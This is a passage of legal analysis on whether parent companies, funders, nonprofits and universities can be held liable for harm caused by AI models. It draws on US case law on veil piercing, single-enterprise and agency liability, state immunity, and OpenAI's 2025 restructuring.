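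The California Court of Appeal's opinion in *Toho-Towa Co., Ltd. v. Morgan Creek Productions, Inc.* (2013) describes such a group in more detail. Toho-Towa, a Japanese distributor, negotiated with Morgan Creek Productions in Los Angeles for the Japanese rights to the film *The Good Shepherd*. After they agreed on terms, Morgan Creek's lawyer explained that a Dutch affiliate would sign the contract and a Bermudan affiliate would guarantee it. He assured Toho-Towa that both would have enough money. The Dutch company came to owe about $4.5 million and never paid. With interest and legal fees, the judgment against the two affiliates exceeded $5.7 million.

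James Robinson owned all three companies and was the only person who could settle the dispute. The Bermudan company had no employees and no bank account. Morgan Creek's staff negotiated deals for both affiliates and did their legal and financial work. The licence fees owed to the Dutch company went straight to the Bermudan company's lender. The court upheld an order adding Morgan Creek to the judgment. The result would otherwise have been unjust because Morgan Creek had promised that the money would be there while running the affiliates so that none arrived.

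The facts look overwhelming partly because Morgan Creek's lawyer filed no evidence against the motion. Its outside accountant later swore that the companies had separate board meetings, different directors and officers, and separate funds, but the trial judge refused to admit the statement. A better-prepared group might have done better on similar facts.

A California court can add a company to a judgment against its affiliate without a new trial, provided the company controlled the earlier case. In *Toho-Towa*, Morgan Creek had chosen the lawyers, discussed strategy with them and paid their bills. A parent that took over the defence of its training subsidiary would give the victims the same argument for adding it to the judgment.

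### Texas: common purposes are not enough

The Texas Supreme Court considered the theory in *SSP Partners v. Gladstrong Investments (USA) Corp.* (2008). A five-year-old boy had died in a house fire, and his parents sued two companies over a lighter whose child-resistant mechanism they considered defective (Whitaker Chalk, 2009). A seller of the lighters then tried to make Gladstrong, the alleged manufacturer, reimburse it (FindLaw, 2008).

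Texas courts had decided whether companies were a single business by looking at factors such as common employees and offices, centralised accounting, a shared business name, one company paying another's staff, and undocumented transfers of money. The Texas Supreme Court held that such facts could not create liability on their own. It wrote that setting up affiliates to limit liability while pursuing common goals "lies firmly within the law and is ...". The claimant must also show abuse that the corporate form should not protect, such as fraud, evasion of existing obligations, circumvention of statutes, monopolisation or crime.

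California and Texas therefore both require more than shared ownership and operations. A California judge can look at the whole arrangement and ask whether the result is unfair, but the Texas court expressly ruled out relying on an individual judge's or juror's sense of unfairness. If a training company were thinly funded, a California judge might find that unfair, whereas victims in Texas would have to show that it was one of the listed abuses or something similar.

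The court sent part of the case back because Gladstrong might still be liable as the lighters' apparent manufacturer, meaning a company that presents a product as its own. Being part of a corporate group did not protect it from that claim.

Ricks (2025), in *The Political Commitment of the Supreme Court of Texas*, argues that the court's decisions on controlling owners show a political commitment to protecting them, and that this commitment has led the court to reason beyond the law and sometimes against it. If Ricks is right, the court is unlikely to add to the list of abuses.

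Louisiana courts are much more willing than Texas courts to let a claimant treat affiliated companies as one business. Energy and the Law's *The Oil Patch and the Single Business Enterprise Doctrine* (2017) considers an oil business that uses separate companies for its leases, well operations, services and workers. It concludes that whether a claimant can treat them as one depends on whether the case is in Texas or Louisiana. In a Louisiana appeal, Judge Charles Jones upheld an order that used the single-enterprise theory to make one company, C. Napco, pay a judgment against another, L.M.J.D.

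In *Mortimer v. McCool* (2021), Pennsylvania's Supreme Court recognised the theory that affiliated companies can be treated as one business, but the claimant, who had been injured by a drunk driver, lost. *Unaffiliate the Affiliated*, a law firm's note on Pennsylvania law, lists common ownership, gross undercapitalisation and neglected corporate formalities among the factors courts there consider.

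### South Carolina: the theory with a condition

South Carolina's leading case, *Pertuis v. Front Roe Restaurants, Inc.* (2018), arose from a dispute among shareholders. Mark and Larkin Hammond owned three restaurants through three companies, two in North Carolina and one in South Carolina. Their manager, Kyle Pertuis, earned shares as part of his pay. By 2007 he had 10 per cent of each North Carolina company but only 1 per cent of Front Roe, the South Carolina company, which was the most profitable. He was to receive another 9 per cent of Front Roe if its yearly profit reached $500,000, but it never did. The trial judge treated the three companies as one business and awarded him 7.2 per cent of Front Roe, according to Justia's *Pertuis v. Front Roe Restaurants, Inc* (2018).

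The South Carolina Supreme Court reversed that award. All five judges accepted the single-enterprise theory, which by their count at least fourteen states recognise in some form, and adopted the Texas court's reasoning on abuse. Besides showing intertwined operations, Pertuis had to prove bad faith, fraud, wrongdoing or some injustice caused by blurring the companies together, and he had not. According to the National Law Review's *Update on Piercing the Corporate Veil* (2019), this test was stricter than the one the state's lower courts had used.

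Those lower courts had decided a case much closer to AI training. In *Kincaid v. Landing Development Corp.* (1986), one company owned the land for a housing development, another sold the houses and a third built them. When the buyers sued over negligent construction, the South Carolina Court of Appeals held all three liable, citing little more than their common shareholders, officers, offices and letterhead. After *Pertuis*, those facts alone should no longer be enough.

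In practice the change may be smaller. The same lower court found a single enterprise in each of the first two appeals it decided after *Pertuis*. In one, *Walbeck v. The I'On Company* (2018), developers had promised a homeowners' association a dock and a park, then secretly sold them to someone else. JD Supra's *Single Business Enterprise Theory* reports that the court relied on how shared staff and owners had acted together to profit at the homeowners' expense. The National Law Review article suggests that the court may be weakening the new requirement, since it quoted only the milder passages of *Pertuis*.

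*Pertuis* also makes it less safe for a parent to rely on incorporating its subsidiary in a state with favorable law. The South Carolina Supreme Court applied its own state's law to all three restaurant companies, including the two from North Carolina, because whether several companies operate as a single business is not really a question about the internal workings of any one of them. Other courts may not agree, and much of the conduct in *Pertuis* took place in South Carolina. Still, a group with four Delaware companies and one Californian office cannot be sure that Delaware law will decide whether it is a single business.

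### Would this end limited liability for groups?

If shared staff, money and purposes were enough to make a group one business, almost no corporate group could keep its companies' debts separate, because groups exist to share those things. Bloomberg Law's *I Am Not My Sister's Keeper* (2013) points out that private equity firms bundle the companies they own to gain from combining them. Under Berle's original version of the theory, each of those companies could owe the debts of all the others.

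Treating a group as one business would also impose costs on outsiders. A bank that lent to the safest company in the group might have to share that company's assets with people injured by the riskiest one, so lenders would have to investigate the whole group before dealing with any part of it. A minority shareholder in one affiliate could lose money because of an accident at another. Groups could also respond by hiring unrelated contractors for dangerous work, and those contractors might have even less money than a subsidiary to compensate victims.

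Under Berle's theory, the parent's shareholders would keep their limited liability, which encourages people to invest in businesses they do not run. They would lose only the additional barrier between one part of the business and another. The whole business would have to pay for the harm it causes, as most people probably assume it already does.

That answer is stronger for accident victims than for creditors who chose their debtor. Toho-Towa, for example, could have insisted on Morgan Creek's signature. So there is a fair case for applying Berle's theory to injury claims but not to contract claims, though the California and Texas courts have not drawn the line there.

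Courts have largely avoided the objection by requiring abuse, but they have also given up most of what was distinctive in Berle's proposal. Stephen Presser, a law professor whose treatise the court cited in *Toho-Towa*, warned that single-enterprise tests might let claimants avoid proving injustice. The court answered that California still requires that proof. Claimants can therefore pierce the corporate veil to reach sister companies, but this is of little use to those who don't already have evidence of abuse.

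### Liability for taking part

A funder with no shares in the trainer is mostly safe from the single-enterprise theory, since the tests start from common ownership. But participation liability does not depend on ownership. California holds manufacturers strictly liable for defective products, so an injured person need not prove carelessness, and its courts have extended this liability to shops, wholesalers and companies outside the normal chain of sale.

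In *Kasel v. Remington Arms Co.* (1972), the California Court of Appeal held Remington strictly liable after a man was injured by a defective shotgun shell that a Mexican company had made under Remington's trademark. Remington owned 40 per cent of that company and had substantial control over how it made ammunition. The court reasoned that Remington was more involved in producing the shell than a typical retailer. It stressed that the decision was limited to the facts of the case, including Remington's right to control quality.

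In *Bay Summit Community Assn. v. Shell Oil Co.* (1996), Justice Haller considered a more distant company. Shell sold plastic resin to the manufacturers of a plumbing system, who used it to make the pipes. The pipes were fine and nobody alleged a defect in the resin, but the fittings, made of another company's plastic, cracked and leaked in twelve condominiums.

But Shell had done far more than deliver resin. One of its managers explained in a 1981 memorandum that almost all the manufacturers were small companies, so Shell had to promote the system for them. It trained their sales staff, advertised to builders and published a newsletter called "The Polybutylene Piper". After only 10 per cent of a plumbing-code body's members voted to approve the system in 1980, Shell lobbied them and won a majority the next year. Its marketing director confirmed in writing that Shell's sales staff did not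 tell customers about the potential problems with the fittings.

The court ruled that a company in Shell's position can be strictly liable if three things are true:

- It received a direct financial benefit from its activities and from the sale of the product.
- Its role was integral to the business, so that its conduct was a necessary factor in bringing the product to the first consumers.
- It had control over the making or distribution of the product, or a substantial ability to influence it.

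Shell still won the appeal. The court overturned the verdict because the instructions had let the jury find Shell liable for its marketing without properly requiring these elements. The ruling is good authority for the test, but it doesn't show how a jury would have applied it.

A company that pays for a frontier model could meet the test without owning any of the trainer. Suppose a cloud company supplies the chips, takes a share of the revenue, sells access to the model through its own platform and can delay a release. It benefits directly from sales, and its power to delay a release gives it influence over distribution. If the trainer could not have afforded the chips otherwise, the cloud company's support was probably a necessary factor. This is a stronger case than Kodak's ordinary oversight of Atex would have been, because the cloud company's influence concerns the product itself.

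A donor that gives a university money, receives nothing from the model and has no say in its release would not meet the benefit or influence requirement. Stability AI's part in the first Stable Diffusion lies between these examples. It supplied the servers and made money through DreamStudio, but the English evidence left its influence over development unclear, and an American court would have to decide that.

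One legal limit that would help the cloud company comes from the California Supreme Court's decision in *O'Neil v. Crane Co.* (2012). A seaman's family sued companies whose valves and pumps the Navy had used with other manufacturers' asbestos parts. The court held that a manufacturer is generally not liable for harm from someone else's product unless its own product contributed substantially to the harm or it took a substantial part in creating the harmful combination. A company that only sells chips would rely on this rule and very likely win.

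Strict liability also applies only to products, and courts may not treat every form of a model as a product. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan (2026) identifies open release, private access and a developer's internal use as situations where product liability fits badly. He prefers negligence, which depends on whether the defendant took reasonable care. If the courts follow him, the funder's involvement would still matter, but victims would have to prove that the funder was careless.

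### Four companies, one model

Suppose a parent divides its AI business among four companies it wholly owns. The chip company owns $10 billion of chips and rents them to the rest of the group. The staff company employs the researchers. The training company rents the chips, borrows the researchers and has $5 million. The access company sells the model to the public and has $200 million. The model causes $1 billion of harm because the researchers ignored an obvious danger in the data, and the victims win a judgment against the training company.

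The victims can probably recover from the access company without arguing that the group is one business. It sold the model, so in product law it is like a shop. If a model is not a product, they can argue that the company was careless in what it sold. The staff company could also be liable, since employers are normally liable for their employees' negligence at work. But it would reply that it had lent the researchers to the training company, which was directing them, and it may have little money beyond the next payroll. Even if the victims collect everything the access and training companies have, they will still be $795 million short.

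The chips could cover that, unless lenders have a prior claim on them. But there is nothing wrong with the chips, so the chip company is in the position Shell would have been in if it had only sold resin. A claim for participation liability would fail unless the company also influenced how the group made or released the model. Charging a fixed rent would help the company, because its income would not depend on sales of the model.

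The victims would therefore need single-enterprise liability. In Texas they would probably lose, because dividing a business in advance is lawful there, unless the parent had moved the chips into a separate company after the claims arose to avoid paying them. In South Carolina they could point out how closely the group resembles the one in *Kincaid*, but they would also have to show the bad faith that *Pertuis* requires.

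The victims would have a better chance in California. They would look at where the customers' money went. If the access company collected all of it and the training company received only enough to cover its monthly bills, the training company would be in much the same position as Morgan Creek's Dutch affiliate. But Morgan Creek had misled Toho-Towa, and nobody had misled the victims, so they would have to argue that leaving a dangerous business without money for its victims is unjust enough by itself. The group could weaken that argument, and improve its chance of keeping the chips, by insuring the training company or leaving it a reasonable share of the revenue.

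The victims might also argue that the four companies were in a joint venture, which can make each member liable for the others' acts without proof that anyone abused the corporate form. Advocate Magazine's *Cracking the corporate shell game to find deeper pockets* cites *Cochrum v. Costa Victoria Healthcare* (2018), in which the company that owned a nursing home and the company that ran it were in a joint venture for purposes of liability to a patient. The chip company would deny that it shared in the project's profits or control, so lawyers for both sides would look first at the rental contract.

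## What changes when the trainer is a nonprofit or a university?

Veil piercing and the single-enterprise theory both start from ownership, and nobody owns a nonprofit. It may have members, but *The Untested Shield* (Pumphrey, 2023) reports that members of a Texas nonprofit normally do not elect the board and receive nothing if it closes. A company that pays a nonprofit to train its model can therefore argue that the nonprofit has no owner for the victims to pursue, and that the company is only a donor.

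Some courts have held that a nonprofit's veil can be pierced even though it has no shareholders. In *Barineau v. Barineau* (1995), a wife alleged in her divorce that a nonprofit called Faith Chapel was her husband's alter ego. The trial judge ruled that a nonprofit could never be anyone's alter ego, but the Florida District Court of Appeal disagreed and sent the case back, citing a corporate-law treatise for the rule that someone who in fact controls a nonprofit can be personally liable even though there is no stock to own. An Illinois court had taken the same approach in *Macaluso v. Jenkins* (1981). It asked whether an officer and director had "ownership control" of a nonprofit, and pointed to evidence that this person made most or all of the decisions and intended to profit.

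Texas law has not settled whether veil piercing applies to nonprofits. After a barrel-racing horse struck Karen Ledford, she sued the Kosse Roping Club, a nonprofit, and tried to hold its directors liable because the club had too little capital and no insurance. The trial judge doubted that veil piercing applied to nonprofits, since the legislature had written rules about it only for businesses. Pumphrey draws the opposite conclusion, because those rules restrict veil piercing and the legislature did not extend the restrictions to nonprofits. In 2001, lawmakers dropped a draft that would have covered every kind of entity after a trial lawyers' group objected. In *Ledford v. Keen* (2021), the Fifth Circuit left the question open because Ledford's evidence would have failed anyway. It did not think that undercapitalisation alone could justify veil piercing in Texas.

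### What takes the place of shares

For a company that funds an AI lab, the power to appoint and remove the lab's directors is the nearest equivalent to a majority shareholding, because the funder can replace any director who refuses its instructions. That power alone should not make the funder liable, just as it did not make Kodak liable. A funder with one seat out of nine and no veto probably does not control the lab, but a funder with no seats may still make all the lab's decisions in practice, as the Illinois director did.

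Taking assets out of a nonprofit is harder to justify than taking them out of a company. Those who control a nonprofit cannot declare a dividend, because it may not distribute its income to insiders beyond such things as reasonable pay. If a nonprofit lab gave its funder the weights for free, the funder could not defend this as a return on its investment. The funder would need to show that it had paid a fair price, or that the lab had given the weights to everybody, as CompVis did with the first Stable Diffusion.

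A lab may also depend entirely on one company's chips and money. That should count for little toward making the company liable, since most charities rely on donations and donors would stop giving if they risked having to pay a charity's debts. The California Court of Appeal refused to penalise Diamond for keeping its own subsidiary in business, and a donor with no prospect of profit has an even stronger case. Dependence matters more when the funder uses it to influence the lab's decisions. If a company threatened to cut off the chips unless the lab skipped a safety test, the victims would have evidence that the company controlled the decision that harmed them.

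A court would also ask whose purposes the lab served. LAION and CompVis had their own research programmes before Stability AI supported them. A nonprofit would look much more like a company's product department if the company had founded it, it had one project, and it licensed the result only to that company. The same facts could support a claim that the nonprofit acted as the company's agent.

A claimant who proved all of this would still have to show the injustice that veil piercing requires. The August 2007 digest of *Nonprofit Issues*, a publication on nonprofit law, reported a case in which a jury could make a founder pay because the foundation was undercapitalised, neglected its formalities and was the founder's alter ego. In a case involving an AI lab, the claimant's most useful evidence would probably be that the lab had little capital and gave its model weights to its funder for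 free.

### Related charities that did and did not pay

Charities often divide themselves into several corporations, and claimants then try to collect from a richer one. The leading California case in which this succeeded is *Wollersheim v. Church of Scientology* (1999). Larry Wollersheim, a former Scientologist, had won damages against the Church of Scientology of California, which an appellate court reduced to $2.5 million. A judge later added two other Scientology bodies to the judgment as alter egos of the California church, and the California Court of Appeal upheld the order.

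The decision establishes that separate religious corporations can be liable for each other's debts. It is a less useful guide to how much evidence a claimant needs, because an appeal court asks only whether substantial evidence supported the trial judge's conclusion, as the California Court of Appeal's *Cutler v. Dike* (2010) notes, citing *Wollersheim*. Another judge might have reached a different result on similar facts and also been upheld on appeal.

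The claimants lost *Gopal v. Kaiser Foundation Health Plan, Inc* (2016) in the California Court of Appeal. Saismorn Gopal went to a Kaiser hospital with a headache and vomiting, and a scan showed a brain haemorrhage that the hospital could not treat. If she had been a member of Kaiser's health plan, the doctors would have called a neurosurgeon at another Kaiser hospital and arranged the transfer. She had a different insurer, so a case manager asked that insurer for permission and waited for a bed. Gopal had surgery about fifteen hours after the scan and died two days later.

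Her family sued the hospital, the doctors' group and the health plan, arguing that the three were one business under the plan's control. The court rejected this claim against the plan for two reasons. First, California's health insurance statute expressly allows a plan to own hospitals and contract with doctors, and makes each liable only for its own conduct, so their close ties were not a sign of abuse. Second, the result was not unfair, because the family could still recover from the hospital and doctors. The family sued the plan as well because the state's limit on malpractice damages did not apply to health plans. The court held that the limit was a choice for the legislature and that avoiding it was no reason to treat the three as one business.

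The decision helps a funder whose nonprofit lab has enough money or insurance to pay the victims, since the funder's greater wealth would not then create an injustice. But the funder could not rely on the other half of the court's reasoning, because California's health insurance statute sets out how plans and hospitals may work together, and no similar law approves close ties between an AI company and the nonprofit that trains its model.

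Belonging to the same large organization does not by itself make one nonprofit liable for another's debts. William Sheffield agreed to buy a St. Bernard from a Swiss monastery for $175. The deal fell through, and the monastery kept $60, which it said was the cost of carrying his account. Sheffield sued the Archbishop of San Francisco, among others. In *Roman Catholic Archbishop v. Superior Court* (1971), the California Court of Appeal ruled for the archbishop because sharing a parent organization with the monastery did not make him liable for its debts. Sheffield had to show that the archbishop controlled the monastery.

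### Suing a university

A university lab usually has no money of its own, but the university does. Victims can sue a private university, which is a nonprofit corporation, for its employees' negligence, and it often has enough money that they would not need to sue the funder too. A state university may be immune from such a claim.

The Eleventh Amendment to the US Constitution generally prevents private people from suing a state for damages in federal court. The immunity extends to an "arm of the state", and courts in California have long treated the University of California as one. In the US Supreme Court case *Regents of the University of California v. Doe* (1997), a mathematical physicist sued the university, alleging that it had wrongly refused to employ him at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory after deciding that he could not get a security clearance. The university ran the nuclear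 weapons laboratory under a federal contract.

The federal government had promised to cover any judgment arising from the contract, so a win for Doe would not have cost California anything. The appeals court thought this removed the university's immunity. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, because the university would still have been legally obliged to pay. Justice John Paul Stevens compared the promise to insurance, writing that California would still be a state if it bought insurance against pedestrians stumbling on the steps of its Capitol.

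If a company promises to cover a state university's losses from training a model, the university could keep its immunity in federal court even though the company would pay the damages. Victims could not simply sue the company on that promise, because such a contract normally protects the university and covers only what the university owes.

Despite the amendment, victims can sue in state court to the extent that the state has agreed to be sued. California makes public bodies liable for most of their employees' negligence, though people with injuries usually have only six months to file a claim. Texas accepts much less liability, mainly for vehicles, premises and the use of tangible property, and the Texas Supreme Court held in *University of Texas Medical Branch v. York* (1994) that information is not tangible property. A university there would argue that a model's answers are information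 too. Even if the victims overcame that argument, Texas limits the state's liability to $500,000 for each occurrence, which would be at most $50 per person on average if a model injured 10,000 people and a court treated this as one occurrence.

Photographers and writers whose work a state lab copied are in a worse position, because only federal courts can hear copyright claims. In *Allen v. Cooper* (2020), a film-maker sued North Carolina for copying his footage of Blackbeard's sunken ship, and the Supreme Court held that Congress had not validly removed the states' immunity from such claims. A court can still order state officials to stop infringing, but the copyright owner gets no damages from the state. Baio's complaint about data laundering is therefore strongest where the researchers work for a state university.

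The immunity belongs to the state, which leaves three other possible defendants:

- The researchers. A victim can generally sue them personally in federal court for their own wrongs. A state's promise to pay their damages does not by itself make them immune, according to earlier appeals court decisions discussed in *Regents*. But few researchers could pay a large judgment, and in Texas a claim over work they did for the university usually has to go against the university instead.
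- A research foundation. Many state universities use a separate corporation to receive grants and own inventions. Whether it shares the immunity depends partly on whether the state would be legally obliged to pay its debts. If the foundation must pay its own, it is a better target, particularly if it also licensed the model.
- The funder. A private company does not become an arm of the state by sponsoring a state laboratory. The victims would still need a reason to hold it responsible, and cases about sponsored research have their own rules.

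### What is left of charitable immunity

American courts once protected charities from most injury claims, partly because they thought damages would use up money donors had given for good works. Most states abandoned this protection during the twentieth century, but some kept parts of it.

Texas still has a Charitable Immunity and Liability Act, passed in 1987, which Pumphrey describes as an attempt to reduce the liability of charities, their employees and volunteers. A charity with enough insurance owes at most $500,000 to each person and $1 million for each occurrence of bodily injury, unless the harm was intentional or reckless. In New Jersey, charities are immune from negligence claims by people who benefit from their work, but not from claims by others.

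Massachusetts matters more for AI because of its universities. It limits a charity's liability to $20,000 for harm from activities that directly served its charitable purpose. The limit does not apply to activities that are primarily commercial. If a university trained a model for a company, the university and the victims would have to argue over whether that was research or commerce. An exclusive licence and a large payment would help the victims' case, and open publication would help the university's.

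None of these rules protects a company that funds the charity. Victims who can collect only $20,000 from a lab therefore have a strong reason to sue its funder, much as the Gopal family sued the health plan. But on the reasoning in *Gopal*, a court could treat the limit as the legislature's choice and refuse to pierce the veil just to get around it. The victims would be better off showing that the funder itself was careless.

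### When the nonprofit is on top

At OpenAI, a nonprofit controls the company that trains the models, which reverses the usual arrangement. OpenAI started as a nonprofit in 2015 and created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019. In a restructuring in October 2025, the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and the business became OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation, which has ordinary shareholders but must also pursue a stated public mission. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation held 26 per cent of the company when the restructuring closed, Microsoft held roughly 27 per cent, and employees and other investors held the rest.

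The Foundation controls the company through a separate class of shares, Class N, which lets it appoint and remove directors, rather than through its 26 per cent stake. Aguilar and Bracy (2026), in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI’s corporate switch from nonprofit status*, point out that the Foundation could sell its entire financial stake and still choose the board. They belong to a coalition that has campaigned against the restructuring and wants regulators to require fuller disclosure before OpenAI sells shares to the public. Axios' *OpenAI files paperwork for an IPO* (2026) reported that OpenAI confidentially filed draft papers for a listing in June 2026 but had not settled on a date.

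The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) records further ties that OpenAI accepted so that the state would not oppose the deal. The Foundation and the company have the same mission. The company must give the Foundation staff time, technology and other reasonable support without charge. A safety committee of the Foundation's board can require changes to a model or stop its release, even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow its release. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) sets out similar conditions. In January 2026 the two boards shared all but one director, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy (2026), and the agreement with California required one more Foundation director to leave the company's board by late October.

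Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI, sued in federal court over its move away from its nonprofit origins. The case could have forced OpenAI and Microsoft to give the Foundation up to $150 billion, Ruwitch (2026) reported. In May 2026 an advisory jury in Oakland found that Musk had sued too late, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted the verdict and dismissed the claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The jury did not consider whether the restructuring had betrayed the nonprofit's purpose, or whether Microsoft had aided the alleged breach. Musk also sought money for the Foundation, not from it, so the verdict does not address whether the Foundation must pay people injured by the company's models.

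A veil-piercing claim against the Foundation would probably fail. Limited liability protects a charity that holds shares just as it protects any other parent, even one that shares directors with its subsidiary. Investors valued the company at $852 billion by the time of the Musk trial, so it is not a thinly funded shell. The free services rest on a written agreement that two attorneys general knew about, and the company can easily afford them, which weakens any argument that they are siphoning.

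The Foundation might also cite *Gopal* and argue that public authorities had approved its close ties to the company. This argument would be weaker than Kaiser's, because an agreement with an attorney general is not a statute. The California memorandum also states that it does not determine anyone's rights in other litigation.

The safety committee creates a more serious risk, because it belongs to the Foundation and can stop a release. In *Bestfoods*, the US Supreme Court presumed that directors who sit on both boards act for the subsidiary when they run its business. But it recognised that a parent can be directly liable if someone who works only for the parent manages the subsidiary's polluting plant. Zico Kolter, the committee's first chair, is an observer on the company's board, not a director. If the committee knew that a model was dangerous and allowed its release, victims could argue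 that the Foundation made that decision itself.

The Foundation would answer that failing to stop a release is not running the business, and that *Bestfoods* interpreted a pollution statute, not the law of negligence. It could add that liability would encourage nonprofits to avoid reviewing models at all. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen has called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he sees no evidence that it ever imposed its values on the company. He meant this as a criticism, but it would help the Foundation in a lawsuit, since a committee that never intervened is harder to portray as the company's manager.

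Even a successful claim might bring in less than the Foundation's size suggests. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), quoting The New York Times, reports that a tax filing put the Foundation's assets at about $167 billion at the end of 2025, almost all of it in OpenAI shares and rights to shares. Victims would need the Foundation's money only if a disaster cost more than the company could pay, but if it bankrupted the company, the shares would also lose most of their value. Victims could then collect only from what the Foundation had already turned into cash or other investments. That amount could become large, because the Foundation has promised $25 billion in grants and will probably have to sell shares to pay for them.

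## Does paying for research make the payer responsible for it?

The OpenAI Foundation chooses the directors of the company that trains the models, but a business that sponsors a university group or an outside nonprofit usually has no such power, and it owns no shares through which a court could hold it liable. Someone harmed by the result will often have to argue that the lab was the sponsor's agent. The law treats some of what an agent does as the act of the person it acts for, called the principal. The claimant does not have to prove ownership or abuse of the corporate form, and the lab can be a genuine institution.

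American judges mostly take their definition of agency from the Restatement of Agency, a summary of the law published by the American Law Institute, a body of judges and lawyers. The Supreme Court of Minnesota adopted that definition in *A. Gay Jenson Farms Co. v. Cargill, Inc.* (1981). It requires one party to consent to another acting on its behalf and subject to its control, and the other to consent to do so. The agreement can be informal, and the parties need not have called it agency or wanted its legal consequences. A claimant can prove the agreement from the way they dealt with each other over several years.

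Payment is not part of that definition. A family that has a house built pays the full cost, but the builder is normally an independent contractor who is liable for his own mistakes, because the family does not tell him how to work.

How much control a claimant must prove depends on the claim. To enforce a contract against a principal, a claimant has to show that the agent had authority to make it for the principal. An injured person usually has to prove more, because courts generally hold a principal liable for an agent's carelessness only if the principal had the right to control how the agent did the work, as an employer does, or told the agent to do the harmful thing. People hurt by an AI model would mostly have to meet this stricter standard.

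### Conditions on a grant

In *United States v. Orleans* (1976), the U.S. Supreme Court considered how many conditions a funder can attach to its money before it becomes responsible for the work. A federal agency, the Office of Economic Opportunity, supplied all the cash for the Warren-Trumbull Council, an Ohio nonprofit that ran anti-poverty programmes. Employees at one of the Council's neighbourhood centres arranged for two young men to drive some children on an outing in private cars. One car hit a parked truck and injured a boy, Joseph Orleans. He and his father sued the United States, but not the Council.

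The family had evidence of more than funding. Federal rules covered the Council's employment policies, accounting and spending, and the agency had to approve its programmes. The agency had also once withheld funding until the Council reorganised and got a new chairman. The federal appeals court thought nobody normally has that kind of power over an independent contractor, and ruled for the family.

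The Supreme Court unanimously reversed. Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote that the question was whether the government supervised the Council's day-to-day operations, and that it did not. Local officials, representatives of the poor and members of business and labour groups sat on the board, while the federal agency's employees were barred from it. The government could attach conditions to its grants without changing its basic relationship with the Council. It also did not matter that the Council had no other source of money.

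Burger relied on *Logue v. United States* (1973), which concerned a county jail that held federal prisoners. The federal government set standards for their treatment and could inspect the jail, but it did not supervise the jail's staff, so it was not liable for their negligence.

A private sponsor cannot rely on these cases quite as easily as the government did. The family in *Orleans* sued under a statute that makes the government liable for its employees but expressly excludes its contractors, and Congress had wanted local people to run the anti-poverty programmes. But the Court added that Ohio's ordinary law drew the line between employees and contractors in the same way. The reasoning should therefore also apply to a company that pays for a university's whole training run, audits the spending and requires safety tests.

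It is less clear whether a threat to stop paying makes the payer responsible. In *Orleans*, the federal agency had used its money to change who led the Council, which had nothing to do with how the children got home. The case would be a weaker defence for a sponsor that used its money to make a lab skip a safety test, because that demand would bear directly on the harm.

### When a lender starts giving orders

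Cargill, the grain company, became liable for the debts of a business that it had only financed. Warren Grain & Seed, in Minnesota, bought grain from local farmers and resold it. In 1964 Cargill agreed to lend Warren up to $175,000 in working capital, and by 1976 the limit had grown to $1.25 million. Warren paid its expenses with drafts drawn on Cargill, printed with both companies' names, and deposited its sales income with Cargill. When Warren collapsed in 1977, it owed Cargill $3.6 million and 86 farmers $2 million. The farmers sued Cargill. A jury found that Warren had been Cargill's agent, and the Supreme Court of Minnesota upheld the verdict.

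The court listed nine signs of control, several of which appear in ordinary loans. Cargill could inspect Warren's books and premises and could stop lending. Warren needed Cargill's permission to mortgage property or pay a dividend, and the 1967 contract also required consent for repairs or improvements costing more than $5,000. Vetoes like these do not make a lender a principal. According to the Restatement, which the court quoted, a lender becomes one when it takes over the management of the business, whatever the loan agreement provides.

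Cargill's instructions to Warren were the deciding factor. Its staff constantly phoned Warren with recommendations and criticised its finances, grain stocks and officers' salaries. An internal memo said Warren needed "very strong paternal guidance". In 1973 Cargill's headquarters told Warren that Cargill had the right to make some of the critical decisions because Warren was using its money, and that a regional manager would work with Warren day to day. The jury found that Cargill's conduct from 1973 onwards had made it Warren's principal. The court also treated Cargill's direction that Warren carry out its recommendations as proof that Cargill had consented to the agency.

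The farmers also had to show that Warren was acting for Cargill and not just for itself. Warren sent Cargill 90 per cent of the grain it bought for the market, and Cargill had a right of first refusal on Warren's market grain. One of Cargill's managers explained, "We were staying in there because we wanted the grain." Cargill argued that it was only Warren's customer. The court answered that a true supplier has an independent business, whereas Cargill financed all of Warren's operations and bought almost all of its market grain.

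Banks and grain dealers warned the court that lenders would stop financing country grain elevators. The court thought ordinary lenders were not at risk, because Cargill had been "an active participant" in the business. But the judges considered all the factors together without saying how much each one counted, so a lender that phones a struggling borrower every day cannot easily tell when its advice has become control.

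Other courts have let lenders become more involved in a borrower's business without making them liable for its debts. In the Fifth Circuit's *Krivo Industrial Supply Company v. National Distillers and Chemical Corporation* (1973), the borrower was Brad's Machine Products, an Alabama maker of fuse parts for munitions. Its owner, John Bradford, had spent the company's profits on racing boats, oil wells and a film. By March 1969, Brad's owed about $1 million to National Distillers, whose Bridgeport division sold it brass. That August, at Bradford's request, National Distillers lent Brad's another $600,000, deferred $630,000 of its unpaid bills and sent one of National's auditors, Leon Rudd, to Alabama.

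Rudd stayed for fifteen months. Every cheque on the company's general account needed his signature, he was supposed to approve purchase orders, and he had the final say over which creditors to pay first. A Bridgeport vice president visited weekly for about half a year to advise on production. A lawyer for National Distillers threatened to fire Bradford and the man who later became the company's president. When Brad's failed, ten unpaid creditors sued National Distillers, and the judge ruled against them without letting the jury decide.

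The Fifth Circuit agreed. Sharing responsibility for some parts of a business was not enough to make National Distillers liable. Rudd could block spending, but he had no substantial part in personnel or production decisions, and each cheque also needed another signature from Brad's. He blocked little spending, and the court concluded that he had little control over Bradford because he approved payments for a house for Bradford, a Mercedes and racing boats. The threat of dismissal meant only that National Distillers could cut off credit, as any large lender can.

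The creditors also relied on a theory that was harder to prove than the farmers' theory. They argued that Brad's was a mere "instrumentality" of National Distillers, a claim related to veil piercing that does not require share ownership. The Fifth Circuit required "actual, participatory, total control" that left the borrower with no independent existence. An agency claim requires less control, so a written instruction from Rudd on some production matter might have helped an injured worker or customer who brought one.

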